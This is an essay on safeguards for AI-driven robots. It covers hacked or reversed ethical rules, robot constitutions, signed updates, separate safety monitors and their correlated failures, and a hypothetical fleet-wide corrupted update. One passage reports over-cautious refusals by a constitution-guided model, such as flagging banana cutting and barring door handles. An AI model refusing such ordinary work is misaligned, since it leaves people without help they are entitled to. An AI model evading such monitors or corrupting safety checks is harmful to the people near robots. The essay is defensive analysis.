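Two years after the experiment in which changing one line of code made a helpful Nao robot harmful, Alan Winfield gave up his view that the benefits of ethical robots outweigh their risks. His Robohub article *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) describes three ways people could corrupt a robot's ethics. A manufacturer might build in unethical behaviour for profit, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. A user or technician might choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. Worst of all, a hacker might alter the ethical rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars and turn the cars into weapons.

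Winfield considers a remedy for each. Ethical standards and the fear of exposure may discourage manufacturers, and designers can remove adjustable settings. He suggests encryption against intruders, or a robot that checks its ethical rules with a secure server and runs without them if the check fails. That fallback is reasonable if the robot's ordinary safety functions are enough on their own. But if only the ethical rules keep an armed robot from firing, a failed check should leave it unable to fire. Winfield doubts that these measures would stop the most determined intruders and concludes that explicit ethics may not belong in safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

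His conclusion depends on the claim that a robot without explicit ethics is much harder to weaponise. One way to test this claim is to ask which parts of an ethical layer a designer could leave out without making the robot unsafe around people.

| Part of the software | Needed for ordinary safety near people | Needed for a layer like the one in the Nao experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people | Yes | Yes |
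| Predicting where they will move | Yes, a few seconds ahead | Yes |
| Predicting whether the robot will get in their way | Yes | Yes |
| Representing what is good for them apart from injury | Rarely | Yes |
| Ranking actions by how well a person fares | No | Yes |
| Power to start an action as well as stop one | Rarely | Yes |

Winfield is right about the lower half of the table. Without the parts listed there, an intruder has no ready-made score to reverse and has to write his own goal. The power to start actions matters most. Corrupting a module that can only stop the arm removes the protection, but something else in the robot still has to start an attack. The Nao's layer, by contrast, could make the robot walk and point. Arkin's governor mainly blocks attacks, but in his simulations the software beneath it proposed attacking every enemy it identified, so removing the governor would have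 been enough to cause unlawful killings.

Leaving ethics out of a robot protects people better against deception than against violence. To mislead someone in a shell game, the robot must know which cup is good for him, but to strike him, it mainly needs to know where he is and where he will be. Any robot that works near people needs to predict them anyway, and that ability is harder to build than the ethics. Leaving out the ethics also removes any refusals they would have produced.

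Winfield's choice is also harder now than in 2018, when he could treat ethics as a module that a designer adds or omits. A language-model planner learns what hurts people from its training text. It still has that knowledge if its designer omits an ethical layer, and it makes little sense to keep the knowledge but remove the planner's refusals to cause harm.

If ethics is left to people, someone still has to consider the harms a robot could cause. One way is an ethical risk assessment, which extends an ordinary safety assessment to ethical, social and environmental harms. In *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) apply one to an imaginary smart teddy bear, using the British standard BS 8611, and find that considering ethical risks leads to changes in the design. Designers can make these changes before the toy reaches a child, without giving it any moral reasoning.

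### Safe robots or moral robots?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins have a different objection to moral machines. They think nobody has shown a need for them. Guards on lawnmowers and sensors on lift doors prevent injuries, and no one proposes teaching these machines ethics. A dog that visits patients in a care home needs training to be safe, but it doesn't have to reason about right and wrong. A machine can also be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role in it. For example, Corti, an AI that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, advises a human operator, who makes the decision. If a machine is too complex to predict, they would restrict where it works. They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, and suggest calling good robots "safe robots".

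In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but they argue that safety isn't enough in three kinds of case: when doing nothing lets someone come to harm, when a robot must weigh one person's safety against another's, and when safety conflicts with another value. A merely safe robot won't pull a drowning person out of a river. A robotic triage nurse may have to choose between patients because there isn't enough medicine for everyone. A robot concerned only with safety might insist that a patient take a drug he has every right to refuse. In such cases, they want the robot to make a moral judgement if asking a human would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

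Many of the examples used to argue that robots should have ethics of their own need less moral reasoning than they seem to. "Never force medicine on a patient" and "call for help if someone falls into the water" are fixed rules, which a hospital or manufacturer can write in advance. Triage is harder, but a hospital can set the order of priority beforehand too, and most decisions about care allow time to phone someone. The best example is a driverless car that can't avoid a crash, because it has a fraction of a second to act and someone will be hurt whatever it does.

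Some of the disagreement is about words. Formosa and Ryan would count a car as a simple moral agent if it swerved towards the lane with fewer pedestrians to maximise happiness. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reserve the term for reasoning that goes beyond safety. A robot that won't hand a baby a knife could be moral by one standard and merely safe by the other, with the same result for the baby. The practical disagreement is over how much discretion to give the robot in cases its designers didn't foresee. Designers can foresee an open order to kill. If someone disguises the order as an errand, more discretion might help the robot notice, but would also lead it to suspect more innocent errands.

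### Care, warehouse and military robots

Limiting a robot's force protects people less in a care home than elsewhere, because a frail patient can die from a wrong dose or an unanswered call. This is a strong reason to let a care robot refuse orders. It should check who is giving an order and fetch a nurse at once whenever it refuses, since a mistaken refusal could be fatal. There is also a case for giving it some ethics of its own at night, when a patient may fall or decline a drug with no one else in the room. Arkin told Robohub that he believed his approach could carry over to service robots, and that his group had developed an "intervening" governor for health care. Fixed rules and a nurse on call would probably cover most of these situations. Letting a robot decide the rest could leave staff with less practice in making moral decisions, a concern that both sides of the dispute over moral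 machines take seriously.

A warehouse robot has the least use for ethics of its own. It handles boxes, its employer can keep people out of its working area, and there is usually a supervisor to ask. Robbins calls this kind of separation envelopment and gives the example of a dishwasher, whose box contains splashing that would otherwise be dangerous. A humanoid that walks among the staff is harder to enclose, so the ability to refuse orders becomes more useful. Briggs and Scheutz worry about a disgruntled employee who tricks a robot into wrecking the workplace and makes it look like a malfunction. Checking the employee's role wouldn't stop someone entitled to give the order, but a robot that refused to move heavy loads towards people might, and stopping a warehouse robot by mistake mostly costs money.

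The limited version of a military robot is either unarmed or fires only at targets that a person has selected. It avoids relying on a machine to recognise civilians, but it can't stop a person from targeting them on purpose. A robot that can refuse orders could. In Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No*, the interviewer compares such refusal with the judgement that soldiers have to use when they receive an illegal order. Commanders may dislike a weapon that sometimes refuses to fire, because it is harder to predict. Formosa and Ryan, who support moral machines in general, also think there may be good reason to keep a human in the loop for weapons designed to kill. For these weapons, a governor is easiest to justify as an additional check that can block a shot after a person has approved it. If it replaced the person, civilians' safety would depend on the machine's ability to recognise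 them, which Arkin listed as an unsolved problem.

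## Choose safeguards and estimate what each achieves

Refusals and ethical governors both rely on software recognising that something is wrong. A designer can combine them with safeguards that don't, such as a weak motor. Each safeguard acts on at least one of the four conditions for a deliberate killing (someone aims to kill, the robot has a matching goal, its body is able and in position, and nothing stops it). If two safeguards act on different conditions, their effects multiply, as long as one event can't disable both.

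### Limits on force and speed

A limit on force or speed acts on the robot's body, so it can hold whatever goal the software has taken on. If an arm has an effective mass $m$ (the part of its weight behind the blow) and hits someone at speed $v$, the energy of the blow is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} m v^2.$$

An arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms moving at 2 metres per second has 8 joules of kinetic energy. Slowing it to a quarter of that speed, half a metre per second, cuts the energy to a sixteenth, or half a joule.

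Limits on a robot's force or speed are more dependable when they are built into its mechanical parts than when they are stored in its main program. A small motor can't push harder than its design allows, and a clutch that slips above a certain load works without software. Anyone who can change the main program can also change a maximum speed stored there, even if the brochure lists that limit under hardware.

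Barez points out that safety standards for industrial robots assumed engineers could map an arm's path and contain the risk with a cage or a laser tripwire. A humanoid in a kitchen has no fixed path. He proposes a physical emergency brake and zones around people that the arms can't enter. Neither would depend on the AI being right, although the zones need sensors that find people.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) with other measures that enforce physical constraints. These work against collisions but can't detect harmful intent or recognise when handing over a knife is dangerous. Limits on force and speed therefore mainly prevent blows and crushing, but a blade, boiling water or the wrong medicine can kill with very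 little force.

The force limit makes the robot work more slowly and carry lighter loads, but it is easy to check. An engineer can have the robot strike a force sensor and see whether the reading is too high. Repeating this test after each repair and software update can reveal a failed limit before anyone gets hurt.

A lawsuit against Figure AI, an American maker of humanoids, involves a test of this kind. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed the complaint in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes his allegation that, in an impact test that July, a robot generated force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". By his calculation, this was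 more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep in the steel door. He claims the company more or less abandoned an effort to add an emergency stop button.

Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are falsehoods it will discredit in court. Gruendel wants damages and a jury trial. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a note by the French law firm DDG, says he is suing for retaliation and wrongful termination, so a court could decide the case without determining how hard the robot hits. These accounts date from the weeks after the filing, when the allegations were untested, so anyone relying on the case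 should check the court's docket for later rulings.

If the measurements are right, at least one general-purpose humanoid is already strong enough to kill a healthy adult, which is more strength than it needs to make tea. The refrigerator incident, if it happened as Gruendel describes, also shows that such strength is dangerous even when nobody intends harm.

### Robot constitutions

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that a designer places in front of each request to the robot's language model. It acts on the robot's goal, because the model is supposed to reject orders that break the rules. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, describe how a team at Google DeepMind generated such rules from pictures:

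1. The researchers started with images of ordinary homes and offices, recorded by mobile robots and by people wearing cameras.
2. A model that handles both images and text suggested a dangerous addition, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator put it into the picture.
3. The first model invented situations to go with the new picture. It wrote desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions for each, along with rules against the undesirable ones. One rule was never to point a running chainsaw at a living being.
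4. A merging program went through the long list of rules and kept a rule only if it added something new and didn't conflict ethically with the ones already chosen.
5. A language model looked for a case that would break a rule and then amended the rule to cover it. The researchers repeated this step up to ten times.

The last step deals with rules that are too blunt. Asimov's First Law, for example, might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because the operation would injure the patient. Amending the law to require the robot to minimise harm could let it operate.

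To test the constitutions, the team asked the model Gemini 1.5 Pro whether various instructions violated them and compared its answers with people's judgements of which instructions were undesirable. The questions came from the altered pictures, injury records from American hospitals, and moral dilemmas. To imitate a model whose values someone has corrupted, the team also repeated the test after telling the model to reverse its sense of good and bad but still follow its constitution strictly.

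The table shows how often the model agreed with people.

| Constitution | Characters | Normal values | Reversed values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules inspired by science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

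Under normal conditions, even the best constitution on average improved agreement by only four percentage points. The model without a constitution was also asked a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable, so part of the difference may come from the wording. The comparison between constitutions is fairer. With reversed values, the longest one did 16 points better than Asimov's laws. Sermanet and colleagues think this is because a specific rule, such as not leaving a fenced area, can be applied without a sense of good and bad. A constitution that refers only to what a good person would do depends heavily on the model's own values.

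More amendments didn't always help. The average for Asimov's laws fell from 75.1% to 67.7% after ten rounds of amendments. Few people would read all of the most successful constitution, which is nearly 300,000 characters long, and including it in every request would slow the robot down. The version with 32 rules is 24 times shorter and scores only two points lower.

A constitution can also make a robot too cautious. In a live demonstration, the model flagged cutting a banana as a problem because it classified the banana as fragile. One generated rule barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision, which might suit some care facilities but would be a nuisance in most homes. The researchers recommend that people review and edit the rules for each setting, and they don't intend their constitutions for uses that require safety guarantees.

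Mistaken refusals are fairly easy to diagnose, because the model can give a reason and cite the rule it applied. When it wrongly accepts a harmful order, there may be no such evidence until the robot acts. Evaluators can look for these errors by regularly checking that the model still rejects a fixed set of harmful orders. The percentages in the table can't be used as estimates of $G$, the chance that the robot takes on a harmful goal, because they combine wrongly accepted orders with wrongly rejected ones.

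### Signed software and secured updates

A constitution is ordinary text, so someone who can write to the robot's memory could edit it, just as Vanderelst and Winfield changed a line of Walter's code. A digital signature protects against this. The maker uses a secret key to compute a signature for each version of the software. The robot has a matching public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to create them. If anyone changes even one character, the signature no longer matches and the robot rejects the file.

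Requiring the maker's key to change the robot's software stops people who can reach the robot or its network connection, but don't have the key, from altering it. It doesn't stop a user from giving a harmful order in plain words, because the order leaves the software unchanged. It also prevents honest owners, such as hospitals, from adapting or repairing the software without the maker's approval, and if the maker went bankrupt, there might be nobody left to give it.

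Sermanet and colleagues suggest a server check for constitutions, similar to the one Winfield considered for ethical rules. The check would use a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the text. They leave the security of the whole system to future work.

Comparing a robot's software with the official release should reveal whether someone has altered that robot. The comparison won't detect a harmful update with a valid signature, because that update becomes the official release, and every robot accepts it and reports no problem. Makers can reduce this danger by requiring two people in different departments to approve each update and by sending it to a small group of robots first.

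### Checks that take the scene into account

A signature can confirm where software came from, and a constitution can forbid known dangers, but neither can settle in advance whether it is safe to pour from a kettle. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond alignment*, an article in Science Robotics, argue that robots need several layers of protection that take context into account. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) summarises their proposals as follows:

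- explicit rules for the AI, including constitutions;
- safety checks at several stages between an order and the robot's movements, so that one failure is less likely to compromise everything;
- training data that teaches the robot when an action is safe or unsafe.

Robey explains that robots used to be safe enough if they shut down at predefined limits, because engineers could anticipate most risks. A robot that responds to new surroundings in real time faces risks that engineers did not anticipate. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichadran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hallway, where safe movement depends on whether it is crowded and whether there is an emergency.

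*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) introduces RoboGuard, one design for such a check. A language model first reasons about the situation and writes safety rules for it. A second stage then produces a plan that follows those rules. For instance, if a child is standing by the stove, the first stage might write a rule to keep a hot pan well away from the child, and the second might send the robot around the other side of the table.

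This type of check can stop an order that is harmless in most situations but dangerous in the current one. It acts on the robot's goal if it rejects the order, and on the last condition if it blocks a plan the robot has already adopted. The check uses extra computing time and occasionally causes refusals in unusual but harmless cases.

The check may fail because the robot did not detect the child, or because it detected the child but wrote a bad rule. An investigator can tell which happened if the robot stores its description of the scene and the rules it wrote. Before deployment, evaluators can test the check in simulation on paired scenes like those in HazardArena.

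### Separate safety modules

The software that checks a plan shouldn't be the same one that proposed it. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) observes that roboticists rarely assume a learned system will behave correctly in every circumstance, and that stronger guarantees often require separating capability from safety. If this works, a maker can improve a robot's capabilities without relying on the improved system to restrain itself.

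Kim and colleagues propose a separate module that every plan and command must pass through before it reaches the motors. The module has a monitoring layer and two gates. The monitoring layer tracks the robot's perception, plans and control commands and estimates the risk. A decision gate can then reject a plan or ask the user what they meant. An action gate checks the commands to the motors and can slow the arm, change its path or stop it.

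In their example, a household robot is carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children might make the robot freeze with the pan in its hand. In the proposed design, the monitoring layer defines a region around the child, and the action gate keeps the robot out of it. The robot stays 1 metre from the child, although 0.3 metres would be enough to prevent a collision, and it slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away.

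The two gates need to be coordinated. If each applies its strictest standard without regard to the other, the robot may reject good plans or keep stopping unnecessarily. The decision gate may also be slow if it uses a large model, so Kim and colleagues want the action gate to make cautious adjustments while it waits for the decision gate.

A further difficulty is that the robot and its safety module may make the same mistakes. They might both use language models trained on much of the same data. Suppose that each fails to recognise 10% of harmful orders. Write $m$ for this rate and $\rho$ for the correlation between their failures. The share of harmful orders that both miss is

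$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m).$$

If the failures are independent, the chance that both checks fail is $0.1^2 = 0.01$, or 1%. If the correlation is 0.5, it is $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.055$, or 5.5%. The second check then catches only 45% of what the first one missed, compared with 90% if the failures are independent. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend that the module share no parameters or training objectives, and as little data as possible, with the system it monitors. They concede that this is hard when both rely on large models.

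Sermanet and colleagues tested a second model as a check on a self-driving robot. They assumed that someone had already compromised the robot's main model, and they asked the checker whether to allow the resulting commands, such as driving into a pedestrian. Without a constitution or special prompting, the checker caught five of seven dangerous commands. It caught all seven with some constitutions, and also with special prompting and no constitution. But seven cases is a very small sample. A checker that catches only 65% of such commands would still catch all seven about 5% of the time ($0.65^7 \approx 0.05$).

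A broken safety module is hard to notice in daily use, because a module that never blocks anything may be broken or may never have been given a dangerous plan. Operators can find out by sending the module harmful test plans while the motors are disconnected. They should also confirm that the robot goes into a safe state if the module crashes. A robot holding a hot pan, for example, should put the pan down before it stops.

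### Control over sale and use

Makers and employers can also influence who gets a robot and where it works. They might sell only to registered businesses, lease robots so they can take them back, or require every user to log in. Such measures act on the first condition by keeping robots away from some people who mean harm. They can also act on the third, for instance by keeping a strong warehouse model out of nursing homes.

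Background checks on buyers do little about an ordinary buyer who turns violent years later. They are also inefficient when nearly everyone is honest. If five out of 100,000 buyers meant harm, a check that wrongly rejected 1% of the others would turn away about 1,000 innocent people to catch at most five. Screening makes more sense for a powerful model with few buyers than for a kitchen robot.

Login records reduce users' privacy, particularly at home. A remote off switch would be useful after a theft, but it lets the maker, and anyone who breaks into the maker's systems, shut down every robot it has sold. If these controls fail, a robot may appear at an address or with a user that isn't on record, or it may stop reporting to the maker. A robot with a poor internet connection also stops reporting, so treating lost contact as a warning sign will produce many false alarms.

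The law affects how much makers invest in these safeguards. Weapons law helps little because it doesn't cover a robot until someone arms it. Barez points out that product liability and consumer protection rules remain untested for AI robots. He expects companies to favour quick deployment over careful engineering until regulators say who is liable. Clear liability would give makers a financial reason to install safeguards that customers won't notice, such as a clutch or a separate module.

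### An invented fleet of 100,000 robots

The value of a safeguard depends on what else could go wrong, which a calculation can illustrate. All of its numbers are invented.

A company has 100,000 robots in homes. Five times a year, someone tries to make one of them seriously harm a person. The robot takes on the goal in 0.6 of these attempts. In 0.2 of those cases it is physically able to do the harm and in position, and in 0.5 of the remaining cases nothing stops it. The expected number of serious harms a year is

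$$5 \times 0.6 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.3.$$

Refusal training that reduces the 0.6 to 0.06 lowers the result to 0.03, and so do hardware limits that reduce the 0.2 to 0.02. On these figures a designer would choose the cheaper safeguard, which would usually be the training.

Now add a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that one corrupted update reaches the whole fleet and gives every robot a harmful goal. The expected harm from this is

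$$0.001 \times 100{,}000 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 10$$

a year. The update can remove the refusal training, because the training is stored in the software. It can't strengthen a motor or remove a clutch, so with hardware limits the figure is 1.

| Safeguards | Harms from separate attempts | Harms from a corrupted update | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 | 10 | 10.3 |
| Refusal training | 0.03 | 10 | 10.03 |
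| Hardware limits | 0.03 | 1 | 1.03 |
| Both | 0.003 | 1 | 1.003 |

The two safeguards looked equal when attackers approached one robot at a time, but they differ about tenfold once a single event can affect every robot.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the update reaches the whole fleet. If the company updated 1,000 robots first and noticed the problem before updating the rest, the expected harm from the update would be $0.001 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, even without hardware limits. Releasing updates in stages would then reduce expected harm more than the hardware limits would, and cost much less. But this works only if the problem becomes visible in the first group, while a weak motor protects people even if the problem goes unnoticed.

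The yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is a guess, but the ranking would change only if the true chance were below 3 in 100,000. At that probability ($0.3 / 10{,}000$), with neither safeguard in place, the corrupted update causes as much expected harm as the separate attempts. The company couldn't determine the chance from experience, because an average of 10 harms a year here means 10,000 harms in one year out of 1,000 and none in the other 999. The chance of ten years without such an update is about 99% if the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 and almost 100% if it is 1 in a million, so a clean record would hardly help the company tell the two risks apart.

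Using 0.2 and 0.5 for both kinds of attack is also questionable. A person who wants to harm a relative can wait until the robot is next to that relative, whereas many robots in a corrupted fleet would be alone or switched off, and people would unplug theirs once they heard the news. If both factors were ten times smaller for the update, it would still cause 0.1 expected harms a year, more than the 0.03 from separate attempts after refusal training.

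The size of each improvement is uncertain too. A tenfold reduction from refusal training is close to what RoboShackles measured, but its model was trained to stay still near visible dangers, not to refuse a determined attacker. The tenfold reduction from hardware limits is purely an assumption. It might be reasonable for healthy adults and far too optimistic for newborns.

The calculation can also include a separate safety module. If the module has its own update system and cuts the last factor from 0.5 to 0.05, the expected harm from a corrupted update to the main software falls from 10 to 1. Adding hardware limits lowers it to 0.1. If the module gets its updates through the same channel as the rest of the robot, one update could disable it too, which would return the expected harm to 10. Evaluators should therefore ask who can change each safeguard and through which channel.

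### Do strong limits make a robot useless?

The calculation includes the harm that hardware limits prevent but not the work they rule out. Lifting a patient who weighs 80 kilograms takes a force of about 785 newtons ($80 \times 9.81$), and a robot too weak to crush anyone couldn't provide it. Agile ONE SN, which lifts 3 kilograms with each arm, can carry a kettle but couldn't help a nurse move someone out of bed. A care robot also has to touch people, so it can't stay out of a zone around its patient. If safeguards leave a robot unable to do the job, care homes won't buy it, and their staff will go on injuring their backs lifting patients.

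A partial safeguard for lifting is to limit the robot's speed instead of its force. Raising a patient by 80 centimetres at a tenth of a metre per second takes eight seconds, which is probably as fast as most patients would like. At that speed the robot can't strike a hard blow, but it is still strong enough to crush someone who can't get away, and patients who need lifting are often unable to.

A physical interlock would reduce that danger. The robot might have its full strength only while a sling is attached or a nurse is holding down a switch, and a corrupted update couldn't attach the sling or hold down the switch. But a nurse would have to be there for every lift, so the robot would save less labour than it was supposed to. A care home could instead buy an ordinary hoist for lifting and use a weak robot for everything else.

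Limits that change with the scene, like the wider clearance around a child in Kim and colleagues' example, interfere less with useful work than fixed limits do. But software sets them, so they may fail with the rest of it. A designer can combine fixed and changing limits by setting a maximum in hardware, high enough for the heaviest permitted task, and letting software impose stricter limits below it. That maximum would be high for a hospital robot that lifts patients. It could be higher still for a warehouse robot fenced off from people, because the fence limits where the robot can go rather than how strong it is. Most household robots need a much lower maximum, since a full laundry basket weighs much less than a person.
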